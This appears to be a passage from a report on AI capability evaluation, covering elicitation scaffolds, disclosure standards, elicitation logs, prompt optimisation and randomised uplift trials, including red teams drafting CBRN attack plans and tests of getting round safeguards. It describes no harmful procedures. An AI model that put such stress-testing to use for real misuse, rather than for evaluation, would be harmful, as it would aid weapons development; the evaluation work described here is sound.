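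METR now uses standard scaffolds for its best-known measurements. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured as the time a human expert would need. The default scaffolds are ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again, and Triframe, which is slightly more complicated and consults an adviser model before each action.

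A standard scaffold gives every model similar help, but it may suit some models badly. In February 2026, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* tested this by running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 in the specialised scaffolds their developers sell, Claude Code and Codex. Neither seemed to do better than METR's own scaffold. This is some evidence against serious under-elicitation, but it covers only two models, both since superseded, and two alternative scaffolds.

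METR also depends partly on what developers tell it. Its risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max drew on its own test results, the model's reasoning, and OpenAI's assertions about elicitation and other matters. An outside evaluator with a few weeks of access can't easily repeat months of work by the people who trained the model, so its conclusion may depend on elicitation it didn't witness.

### What evaluators are now expected to disclose

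Readers of a model's safety report usually have less information than METR had. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. The standard has 28 criteria, each worth a full point, half a point or nothing. Three concern elicitation, and another covers tests under altered conditions.

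- The report must identify the version of the model that was tested, and say whether it is the version that the developer released.
- It must list the safeguards that were active and any attempts to get round them. For full credit, it must also indicate how rigorous those attempts were, for example by giving the time spent.
- It must list the elicitation methods, including prompts, tools, scaffolds and any selection among outputs. Full credit requires a detailed account that covers how the evaluators designed the prompts, the sampling settings and the limits on time or text, with example prompts if possible.
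- It must give the results of runs under importantly different conditions, such as with other tools or safeguards, or state that there were none.

STREAM measures how well a developer describes a test, not how good the test was. In an example McCaslin and colleagues wrote to illustrate full disclosure, imaginary evaluators generate five responses to each question and keep the highest-scoring one. They also give the model up to three more attempts at questions on which it scored badly, and they break complicated protocols into sequences of questions. In the terms used here, this is selection and retries with oracle feedback, plus decomposition. The example discloses all of this, but the resulting score is weak evidence of how the model would do for a user without an answer key.

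In another invented example, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with a better scaffold, and 63.7% with that scaffold, more time and the best of five attempts. The last step changes both the time and the number of attempts, so a reader can't tell how many of the extra 11 points came from taking the best of five. To separate the two effects, the evaluator needs one more result, with the same scaffold, the extra time and a single attempt.

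The UK AI Security Institute wrote *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* mainly for its own teams. Under the protocol, researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot and guard against leaks between tuning and test data. They also report elicitation techniques that didn't work. The institute says this avoids duplicated effort, but readers can also use the record of failed attempts to see how many prompts the best one was chosen from, which they need to know to estimate how much luck contributed to its score.

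Developers of the most advanced models can sign a voluntary code of practice as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, published in July 2025, commits signatories to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as people who might misuse it could. In their evaluations, signatories must also match the tools and scaffolds they expect ordinary users to have. The code suggests giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

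The result again depends on what the evaluator assumes about the misuser. The AI Security Institute distinguishes between skill in eliciting models, expertise in the subject, and computing power. A misuser may have one without the others. For example, a skilled programmer who knows no biology might build an excellent scaffold but miss an error in a protocol that a biologist who knows nothing about scaffolds might notice at once. A test team with both people represents a misuser who has both kinds of skill, so its results may overstate the danger from either person alone.

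Signatories must tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model, and supply at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random choice stops a developer from showing only its cleanest runs. But if evaluators gave the model a hint in one run out of ten, there is a 59% chance that none of five random samples would include it. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

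### An elicitation log

An elicitation log records every prompt, hint, correction, retry and selection, along with the time spent and what the elicitor knew. The requirements above imply much of what it should contain.

- At the start, it gives the model version, active safeguards, scaffold, tools, sampling settings and limits, and says which tasks are for exploring, tuning and testing.
- For each change or message, it gives the exact text, the reason, the tasks involved, the time spent, and the results before and after. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks for most of this, and for labels that distinguish debugging, development and final runs.
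- It includes the prompts and settings that the elicitor tried and dropped.
- For each failed test run, it gives the cause and says whether anyone repaired it, as METR's guidelines require.
- It records what the elicitor knew at the time about the task and its answer.

The last entry goes beyond those requirements, which mostly concern methods and results. Readers need it to tell whether a suggestion was lucky or gave away the answer.

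In the invented example below, an elicitor splits 60 debugging tasks for a model into 3 for exploring, 42 for tuning and 15 for testing. The payroll fault is one of the test tasks.

| Tasks | What the elicitor did | Reason, and what the elicitor knew | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Gave the task text alone | Baseline | 10 min | 17 of 42 |
| Tuning | Added "reproduce the fault before you suggest a cause" to every prompt | Model was guessing; elicitor had read the tuning answers | 90 min | 22 of 42, kept |
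| Tuning | Tried 11 other wordings | Looking for improvements; same knowledge | 15 min | Best got 24 of 42, kept; other 10 dropped |
| Test | Ran all tasks with the chosen prompt | Had seen no test tasks or answers | 5 min | 8 of 15, payroll failed |
| Payroll | Repaired a tool that cut off long files, then reran | Bug could affect any task; had not seen the answer | 40 min | Failed again |
| Payroll | Wrote "think about what happened at 1.30 that night" | Had now read the answer | 1 min | Solved, not counted |

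The log supports a score of 8 out of 15 without task-specific help. It also shows that the model could find the payroll fault once it had the hint, which the score alone would not show. The broken tool may have spoiled other test runs too, in which case the elicitor should have rerun all of them.

The rise from 22 to 24 on the tuning tasks means little. If the 12 wordings were equally good and their scores independent, the best would beat the average by about five tasks by luck. A reader can work this out only because the log includes the 10 wordings that the elicitor dropped.

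A log is more convincing if the elicitor has committed to the important choices in advance. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for preregistering and reporting evaluations. An elicitor could register the final prompt, the number of attempts and the rule for repairs before opening the test set. The elicitor could still change these if a tool turned out to be broken, but readers would be able to see what had changed.

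### Hours and information

In the example, the elicitor spent 160 minutes on work that revealed nothing about the answer to the payroll task, and one minute on a hint that revealed most of it. Counting hours measures the elicitor's effort but not how much the elicitor told the model.

The time an evaluator spends and the information they supply can differ in either direction. Somebody might spend a week repairing a scaffold and raise a model's score from 5% to 60% without supplying any facts about the tasks. A specialist may need only ten seconds to type a hint as valuable as "clocks" was in the payroll example, but that hint draws on years of training that wouldn't appear on a timesheet.

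Hours are still worth reporting because they help a safety team judge whether a misuser could put in the same effort, and help a company estimate what it would cost to repeat a result. An account like the one in STREAM's invented example, in which six researchers work for eight weeks, helps with both, but it doesn't show whether the researchers tuned on the test questions or knew the answers.

Reporting only the information supplied would mislead in a different way. A score obtained with an entirely general prompt might look like one any user could get, even if a specialist team spent two months finding that prompt. Once the team publishes the prompt, the next user can copy it in seconds, so the effort needed to discover how to elicit an ability is a poor guide to how hard the ability will be to use afterwards.

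### When a program does the tuning

A program can now do much of the prompt engineering. In automated prompt optimisation, the program runs a prompt on a set of tasks and scores the results. A language model then reads the scores, and often the failures, and writes new versions of the prompt. The program tests those, keeps the best and repeats until its budget runs out. A person still chooses the tasks, scoring rule, starting prompt and budget, but doesn't need to write the final prompt.

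*Large Language Models as Optimizers*, a 2023 paper by Chengrun Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes an early program that searches for better prompts. On school mathematics problems, it found the instruction "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". With that instruction, Google's PaLM 2 model got about 80% right, compared with 72% for "Let's think step by step", a well-known instruction written by people. Both figures come from test problems that the program hadn't used for tuning. Across the paper's experiments, scores on the tuning problems were often 5 to 20 points higher than on the test problems, so reporting the tuning scores would have exaggerated the results. PaLM 2 is long out of date, but the same gap can appear with any model, because the program picks instructions that score well on the tuning problems.

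Automation can make the leak from test tasks larger, because a program can try far more prompts than a person. By the earlier calculation, the best of 1,000 equally good prompts would score about 16 points too high on 100 questions if the scores were independent. A program that sees the correct answers can also write them into the prompt. After the model fails the payroll task, the program might add "consider whether the clocks changed" to its general advice. The log would correctly show no human help on that task, even though the program had passed information from the answer key to the model.

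Keeping the test tasks away from the program prevents this, unless a test task closely resembles a tuning task. If the tuning set contains another fault caused by a clock change, advice about clocks will carry over to the payroll task. Whether that counts as a leak depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company whose systems often have such faults might reasonably want the advice included, but someone testing whether the model can diagnose an unfamiliar fault would not.

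A program has one advantage over a human elicitor: an evaluator can erase what it learned from the tasks. With 100 tasks, the evaluator can divide them into five groups of 20, let the program tune a prompt on four groups, and test that prompt on the fifth. The evaluator then resets the program and repeats the process with a different group held back. After five rounds, every task has served as a test task once, so the final score rests on all 100 tasks instead of 20 or 30. A person couldn't do this because they would remember tasks from earlier rounds. The score describes the tuning procedure rather than any single prompt, since each round may produce a different one.

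An evaluator can also use the same prompt optimiser, starting prompt and budget for every model in a comparison. This removes differences in how hard people worked on each model, but doesn't guarantee that the models get equal help. If the model that rewrites the prompts is much stronger than the one under test, it may work out how to solve a type of problem and write the method into the prompt. The stronger model is then part of the elicitor, and the evaluator has to account for the knowledge it supplied, just as for a person. If the tested model rewrites its own prompts without access to the test tasks or their answers, the optimiser is part of the scaffold.

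## Randomised trials of people using models

In an uplift trial, the participants elicit the model's capabilities themselves, so their skill with the model is part of what the trial measures. Researchers don't try to remove the effect of that skill, although they would in a test of the model alone.

### What two groups can show

In the simplest design, researchers randomly split participants into two groups, called arms. One arm has the model and the internet, and the other, the control group, has only the internet. Because the split is random, the arms differ only by chance in ability, effort and other traits. The difference between their average scores therefore estimates uplift, which is how much better these people do the task with the model than without it.

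The trial estimates the effect of having access to the model, so someone who barely uses it still counts in the model arm. Researchers can't drop such people, because those who ignore a model may be more able or more confident than the rest, and the arms would then no longer be comparable.

Suppose 10% of the control group find the payroll fault, and 40% of the people with the model do. Access raised the success rate by 30 percentage points for people like these, but the result doesn't show what the model could have done alone. If the model alone succeeds 5% of the time, the users supplied much of the reasoning. If it succeeds 40% of the time, they may just have passed on its answers, and if it succeeds 80% of the time, they made it less successful. Recruiting more people would make the 30-point estimate more precise but wouldn't distinguish these possibilities.

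### Adding the missing conditions

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, therefore recommend at least three conditions: the person alone, the model alone, and the two together. They also advise varying how much training participants have had with the model, which adds a fourth condition. The made-up figures below show what the results might look like.

| Condition | Success rate |
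|---|---|
| Person alone | 10% |
| Person with model | 40% |
| Model alone | 60% |
| Person with model, after training in its use | 65% |

Vaccaro and colleagues use two ratios to compare the conditions. The uplift ratio divides the success rate of people with the model by that of people alone, so it is 40/10 = 4. The synergy ratio divides the same rate by the higher of the two solo rates, the person's or the model's, so it is 40/60, or about 0.67. Because the model alone has the higher rate and the ratio is below 1, people would have done better to copy the model's answers. After training, the uplift ratio is 6.5 and the synergy ratio is just above 1. Training raised the success rate of people with the model by 25 points, so the untrained users were under-eliciting the model.

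The uplift ratio is infinite if nobody succeeds without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has made a new kind of harm possible, but in a small trial it could easily be due to chance. If 5% of people can do the task unaided, a control group of 20 will contain no successes about 36% of the time.

The model-alone condition is a fair comparison only if the model gets the same materials, tools, number of attempts and marking scheme as the people. The participants' training also has to leave out task-specific hints, such as a practice exercise about clock changes before the payroll problem.

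### Novices answering biology questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the few trials that also tested models on their own. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They used eight sets of biology problems that could be done at a computer, with time limits of 1.5 to 13 hours per task. Participants with model access could switch between several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

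There were two cohorts. In the first, ten people, mostly with backgrounds such as English or psychology, answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months. They alternated between working with models on one task and without them on the next. Each person served as their own control, which keeps differences in ability from affecting the comparison, but the order was fixed, not random. Anything a participant learned from a model could help on a later task without one, which would make the uplift look smaller. The other 47 people had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to a coding task and to working with or without models.

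In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices were right about 5% of the time without models and just over 17% of the time with them, so models made them about 3.5 times as accurate. The paper reports "4.16 times as accurate", but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is 2.63 to 6.87, so there is little doubt that models helped.

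Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four question sets for which the study had expert scores. The difference in time limits makes this result less striking, since the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to an hour and a half.

On most of the sets with model-alone results, the best score of all came from a model with no person involved.

| Question set | Novices with models | Models alone |
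|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology techniques | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (research skills) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Work with human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best model |

Zhang and colleagues take the last row as a sign that people add something on more open-ended questions. The evidence for this is thin because that set had only 18 questions, with one participant on each. A score of 27.8% is 5 out of 18, so assisted novices were ahead of the best model by about one question. The researchers also stopped using the set early because participants had found some of the questions posted in full online.

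The comparison with models alone has other weaknesses, which bias it in different directions. On the short questions, each model got a plain prompt with no worked examples, so better elicitation might have increased its lead. But quoting the best model's score overstates the models' performance, because a novice can't know in advance which model will do best on a set of questions, and a researcher who picks it afterwards is relying on the answer key. The models' average score is the fairer comparison for someone who doesn't know which model is best, and on the pathogen questions it was level with the novices' score.

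The longest task, a virology design exercise, is the hardest to interpret. The researchers gave participants the scientific paper the task was based on, but left the models to find the literature themselves. Two of the four models refused most or all of the requests, and the researchers scored every refusal as zero. A person who is refused can rephrase the request or try another model, and about 90% of participants with models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. The instructions for people also accidentally left out a requirement worth three of the ten marks in the final part, so the researchers marked people on seven criteria and models on ten.

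Access to models made no detectable difference on that exercise. People with access scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper had already given both groups most of what a model could have told them. Giving everyone a generous hint can therefore hide uplift that would appear without it.

Participants' behaviour might explain the gaps of 18 and 24 points on LAB-Bench and molecular biology, which these problems don't explain. Some 83% of those with models tried to verify what the models told them, and about half were unsure how to interpret differences between models' answers. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. This is only a correlation, and deferring makes sense only where the model is usually right, but it suggests that some participants rejected correct answers from the models.

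### Where the answers got lost

A larger trial shows at what point people lose the benefit of a capable model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK written descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose among five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website.

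The people with models did no better than the control group at choosing what to do. They did worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so uplift can evidently be negative.

Yet the same models did very well when Bean and colleagues pasted in the full description and asked for the answer. The researchers also searched the conversations to see how often the model had mentioned a relevant condition to its user.

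| Stage | At least one relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full description | 90.8–99.2%, depending on the model |
| Model's messages to users | 65.7–73.2% |
| Users' final answers | below 34.5% |

The drop between the first two rows comes largely from users giving the model incomplete information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users left out important information in their opening message, and only 7 of them mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the same emergency in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

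Users, who lacked an expert's knowledge, were then only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. A model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Users listed 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct.

The model-alone figure of about 95% still overstates what a model could do for a patient without anyone else's help. Doctors wrote the descriptions and included every relevant symptom, along with some irrelevant detail, so the models didn't have to find the symptoms by questioning a patient. The marking may also have favoured the models, since one correct condition was enough and a longer list was more likely to include one. On choosing what the patient should do, which allowed only one answer, models alone averaged 56.3% and people using them less than 44.2%, a much smaller gap in the same direction.

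All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may ask better questions. The problem also affects doctors. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient in place of the human participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and the scenarios that were hard for them didn't match those that were hard for humans. Evaluators can't yet find out how people will fare with a model by simulating them, at least with this method.

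### When the task needs hands

Trials of laboratory work may have no model-alone condition, because a chatbot can't do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory trial run between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. They attempted five tasks that together resembled a workflow with potential for misuse. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Staff taught safety but gave no help with the tasks, and the people assessing the results didn't know who had used a model.

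The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Hong and colleagues found no significant difference on this measure or on any single task.

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it is weak evidence that the models made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models either cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The trial does provide evidence against very large effects. A fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect of safety concern, lies well outside the interval.

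Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, which would have required 75 people per arm. The tasks turned out to be much harder. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial with the same kind of test would need about 350 people per arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, recommends a stricter threshold for claims of new effects: a result at least as extreme should arise by chance less than 0.5% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. Under that threshold, the trial would need about 600 people per arm.

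Vaccaro and colleagues keep the 5% significance threshold and ask for at least a 95% chance of detecting an effect large enough to matter. They argue that in safety work, missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Their rule seems better for a trial meant to reassure people that a model is safe, because a stricter threshold makes a real effect easier to miss. They also recommend testing directly whether the effect is small enough to rule out concern, since a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't establish that.

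People with models did better on measures of partial progress. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without models, and those with models finished about six days earlier. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the model arm completed the step. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold effect on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers pooled the tasks after seeing how few people finished, so the estimate is a reason to run a larger trial but isn't a firm result.

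Hong and colleagues think the participants may have lacked the prompting skill to get the most out of the models. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before random assignment, with exercises that avoided the study's own tasks. Even so, 40% of those in the model arm never uploaded an image. The researchers conclude that the trial may underestimate what more proficient novices could do.

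That may well be true, but the trial can't test it, because everybody had the same training. The researchers point out that people who used the models more were no more successful, but the trial didn't assign how much people used them, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions. Some of the failures also came from the models, which often recommended the wrong materials in one task. Participants in both arms rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that part of what they needed was easier to learn by watching than by reading.

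*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that shows how staff can affect a trial's result. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to carry out a three-day procedure. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 completed it at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, random assignment would put at least three of those four in the model group about 26% of the time.

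In that pilot, experts helped anyone who got stuck, sometimes by helping to write another prompt. This let the researchers watch participants attempt more of the procedure, but it meant the trial compared people who had a model and expert help with people who had the internet and expert help. For this reason, Romero-Severson and colleagues warn against taking the control group's success rate at face value. The help could have hidden an effect of the model by helping people in the control group succeed, or exaggerated one by improving the model group's prompts.

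### Writing a plan and revising one

The uplift from a model may depend on whether a person asks it for a plan or writes one first and asks the model to improve it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study designed to measure both kinds of uplift. The researchers, mostly from Amazon, tested an unreleased model with 527 "red teams", their name for non-experts playing the part of attackers. (The listed group sizes add up to 531.) Each participant was in one of three groups and wrote a plan for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack.

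| Group | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Wrote a plan without the model | Revised it with the model |
| Control only | Wrote a plan without the model | Did not return |
| Treatment only | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not return |

Gupta and colleagues measured help with writing from scratch by comparing the treatment-only group's plans with the day 1 plans of the other two groups. They measured help with revising by comparing the crossover group's day 2 plans with the same people's day 1 plans. Experts scored every plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. The researchers counted uplift as material if some score rose by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of its scale, in both comparisons.

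Only the radiological plans met that standard. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test.

Experts also rated the model's instruction, judging it expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases, 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological. The chemical plans showed no material uplift, although the ratings alone would suggest that the model was about equally dangerous in the chemical and radiological domains. Participants may not have been able to use the advice, or may have found much the same advice online. Expert testers who work without a control group can't tell whether either happened.

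The revision comparison had no group that revised its plans with only the internet. People who return to a plan the next day would probably improve it anyway, so some of the measured improvement may come from having a second attempt. If the control-only group had come back on day 2, the researchers could have measured that part and subtracted it.

Requiring a rise in both comparisons prevents a second attempt from producing a finding of material uplift by itself, but it also makes real uplift easier to miss. Gupta and colleagues report that in at least one domain the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions. Under their rule, a model that greatly helped people write plans from scratch but made existing plans worse would not count as providing material uplift, even though an attacker could ask it for a new plan.

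### Users who differ and improve

None of these trials compared a group trained in using a model with an untrained group, so none has the fourth condition. Practitioners still regard user skill as a serious problem. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials. One interviewee, from an AI company, expected little uplift for a person who had never used such a tool, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it.

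Another interviewee said that people often confuse two questions: how well people do with a model today, and how well they will do in a few years if the company releases it. A safety team usually cares more about the second, but a trial with untrained users measures only the first. Its result may go out of date even if the model never changes.

Most of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues consulted favoured training participants when a trial is meant to measure the most a model could help someone do. Without training, participants may not know, for instance, that they can send a model photographs of a failed experiment. The practitioners often found that people used models less than researchers had expected, though some had seen people rely on them too much. Good training would therefore need to cover both how to question a model and when to ignore it.

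McCaslin and colleagues suggest training both arms. A lesson on asking precise questions or checking sources could also improve web searches, so if only the model arm had it, researchers would count the lesson's whole effect as uplift from the model. Training everyone before the random assignment, as Hong and colleagues did, avoids this. But the result then describes trained people and may overstate how well the general public would do.

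Researchers can also measure participants' skill with AI beforehand and balance it between the arms, as Gupta and colleagues tried to do. Balancing makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show whether skilled users gain more. For that, researchers have to compare the uplift for more and less skilled users. Estimating the difference as precisely as the overall uplift takes about four times as many people, if the two subgroups are equal in size. Few trials are that large. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. A trial with 110 people in two equal arms has less than an even chance of detecting a doubling from 10% to 20%, even without dividing them by skill.

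*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template for stating results without overclaiming, which asks researchers to name the people, task, kind of access, effect size, comparison and period. Stated this way, the medical trial found that UK adults given access to one of three models in 2024 were less likely to name a relevant condition in ten written scenarios than adults using their usual sources. This result does not show how much medicine the models knew.

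### Controls and models that change

The control group in an uplift trial may have a similar model on their phones, whereas the control group in a drug trial usually can't get the drug. If they secretly use a model, the tested model looks less helpful, and so less dangerous, than it is. Suppose the true success rates are 10% without a model and 40% with one. If a fifth of the control group use one, the group's success rate rises to 16% and the uplift ratio falls from 4 to 2.5.

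Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested locked-down laptops, blocked websites, and an "amnesty" after the study in which people can admit to cheating without a penalty. Hong and colleagues used study laptops and blocked AI tools on the network. In their exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control group said they had sometimes used AI to help with the study, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. Participants in different arms can also share tips, so researchers may need to keep them apart or assign whole classes or teams to the same arm.

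Even if the control group follows the rule against using AI, researchers still have to decide what to compare the model with. Search engines now show AI answers by default, and Zhang and colleagues had to tell their control group how to avoid them. An internet without AI is a useful baseline for measuring everything that language models have added, though it's a poor one for deciding whether to release another model when people already have several. But if researchers compare each new model only with the one before, they may find a small uplift every time and overlook a large total, which one interviewee called the "boiling frog" problem.

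Participants also know whether they have a model. They may try harder with one because they expect it to help, or give up sooner without one, so some of the measured uplift may come from expectations. Researchers can hide the assignment from the people who mark the work, but that doesn't remove this effect.

The model may also change. Paskov and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who was designing a cybersecurity study when the chosen model began refusing far more requests, although its name stayed the same. If a change reaches everyone in the model arm at once, the comparison with the control group remains fair, but the result describes a mixture of models. If it reaches only some of them, people in the same arm get different treatments. Developers could solve this by keeping a fixed version available throughout a trial.

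A trial that uses a fixed model version becomes dated as newer models come out. Hong and colleagues instead gave participants new models as they were released, including GPT-5 in the sixth or seventh week of an eight-week trial. This kept the trial closer to real use but left participants little time with GPT-5. Developers had released even newer models by the time the paper appeared, six months after the trial ended.

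Vaccaro and colleagues suggest forecasting uplift instead of running a new trial for every model. Researchers would fit a formula that predicts the uplift ratio from a model's benchmark scores, which are easy to obtain, and run trials only as spot checks or when a forecast is worrying. Fitting the formula would require results from many comparable trials, which don't yet exist. The benchmarks would also have to predict what users achieve, and in Bean and colleagues' trial they largely did not. In several cases a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the matching scenario right.

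## Statistical models that separate the user's skill from the model's

An uplift trial gives one average for everybody who had the AI model, so it doesn't show whether the people who did best already knew more or were better at using the model. If each person does some tasks alone and others with the model, researchers can separately estimate the person's own ability, their skill at using the model, and the model's ability.

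### Better than the person, or better than both

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish human augmentation, a gain over people alone, from human-AI synergy, a gain over both people alone and the AI alone. The uplift and synergy ratios in the previous section make the same two comparisons. (This synergy is a matter of scores, unlike the synergistic information in information decomposition.)

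Their meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier research, started from 5,126 papers. The researchers kept the 74 that reported all three scores. These papers contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. The experiments measured different things, so the researchers divided each difference in performance by the standard deviation of the scores.

On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (0.07 to 0.39).

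The second result depended heavily on which of the two was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but fell 0.54 standard deviations below the AI alone when the AI was better. One of the pooled studies found both patterns, with the same kind of participants and equally accurate AI advice in both cases.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
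|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Part of the average loss may be due to chance, as with the best of 20 prompts, because the researchers always compared the human-AI combination with the higher of two noisy scores, the human's alone and the AI's alone.

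All the experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI systems predate current models. About 85% of the effect sizes came from tasks with a fixed set of options, and in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. These people were mostly choosing between options, and few had to get an answer from a model through a long conversation. On tasks with open-ended answers, the combination did 0.19 standard deviations better than either the person or the AI alone, but with only 34 effect sizes that could be chance. The −0.23 figure is therefore a poor guide to how people do with a current model. The losses where the AI was stronger may persist with newer models, since the medical trial in the previous section found the same thing with chatbots.

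The participants also had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. The typical study had one session, about 30 tasks and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers told participants the right answers.

| Studies | Effect sizes | Combination compared with the better of the two (95% interval) |
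|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

An explanation may make wrong advice more persuasive unless people can find out how often the advice is wrong. However, none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, and those that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues call their evidence tentative. If they are right, a person's skill with an AI system can change within a single study, and an average over all the tasks understates their final skill.

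### Item response theory

To estimate a person's skill, researchers have to account for the difficulty of the questions. If one person gets 6 of 10 hard questions right and another gets 7 of 10 easy ones, the second has the higher score but is probably less skilled.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, puts people and questions on one scale. Each person has an ability θ and each question a difficulty d, and the chance of a right answer is

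σ(θ − d)

where σ is the S-shaped curve from the hinted forecasts, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit more ability raises that to 73%, and two units to 88%. If the hard questions above have difficulty 1 and the easy ones −1, the first person's ability comes out at about 1.4 and the second's at about −0.15. On questions of difficulty 0, they would score 80% and 46%.

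Nobody can observe abilities or difficulties directly, so a program estimates them from everyone's answers at once, choosing the values that make those answers most probable. A Bayesian version also assumes beforehand that most people are fairly near the average, so it doesn't treat someone who got three out of three as infallible. Many versions also give each question a discrimination value, which controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

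AI models and people can take the same exam. *Do great minds think alike?* (Gor, Daumé and colleagues) analysed over 300,000 answers to quiz questions from about 70 AI systems and 155 people. It found that people and systems were strong in different areas of knowledge and kinds of reasoning, so a single number for each test-taker can hide these differences. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) warns that data from AI benchmarks often differ from data from human testing.

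### Two abilities for each person

Ordinary item response theory gives a person one ability. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, give each person two, one for solving problems alone and one for solving them with an AI model. They estimate the AI model's own ability separately. A simple set of equations with these three parts is:

- person alone: σ(θ − d)
- model alone: σ(α − d)
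- person with model: σ(α + κ − d)

Here θ is the person's solo ability, α is the AI model's ability, and κ is what the person adds when working with it. If κ is zero, the person does as well as someone who copies the model's answers, and if it is negative, the person makes those answers worse. Riedl and Weidmann fit a more elaborate Bayesian model that also accounts for how a user's approach shifts from moment to moment.

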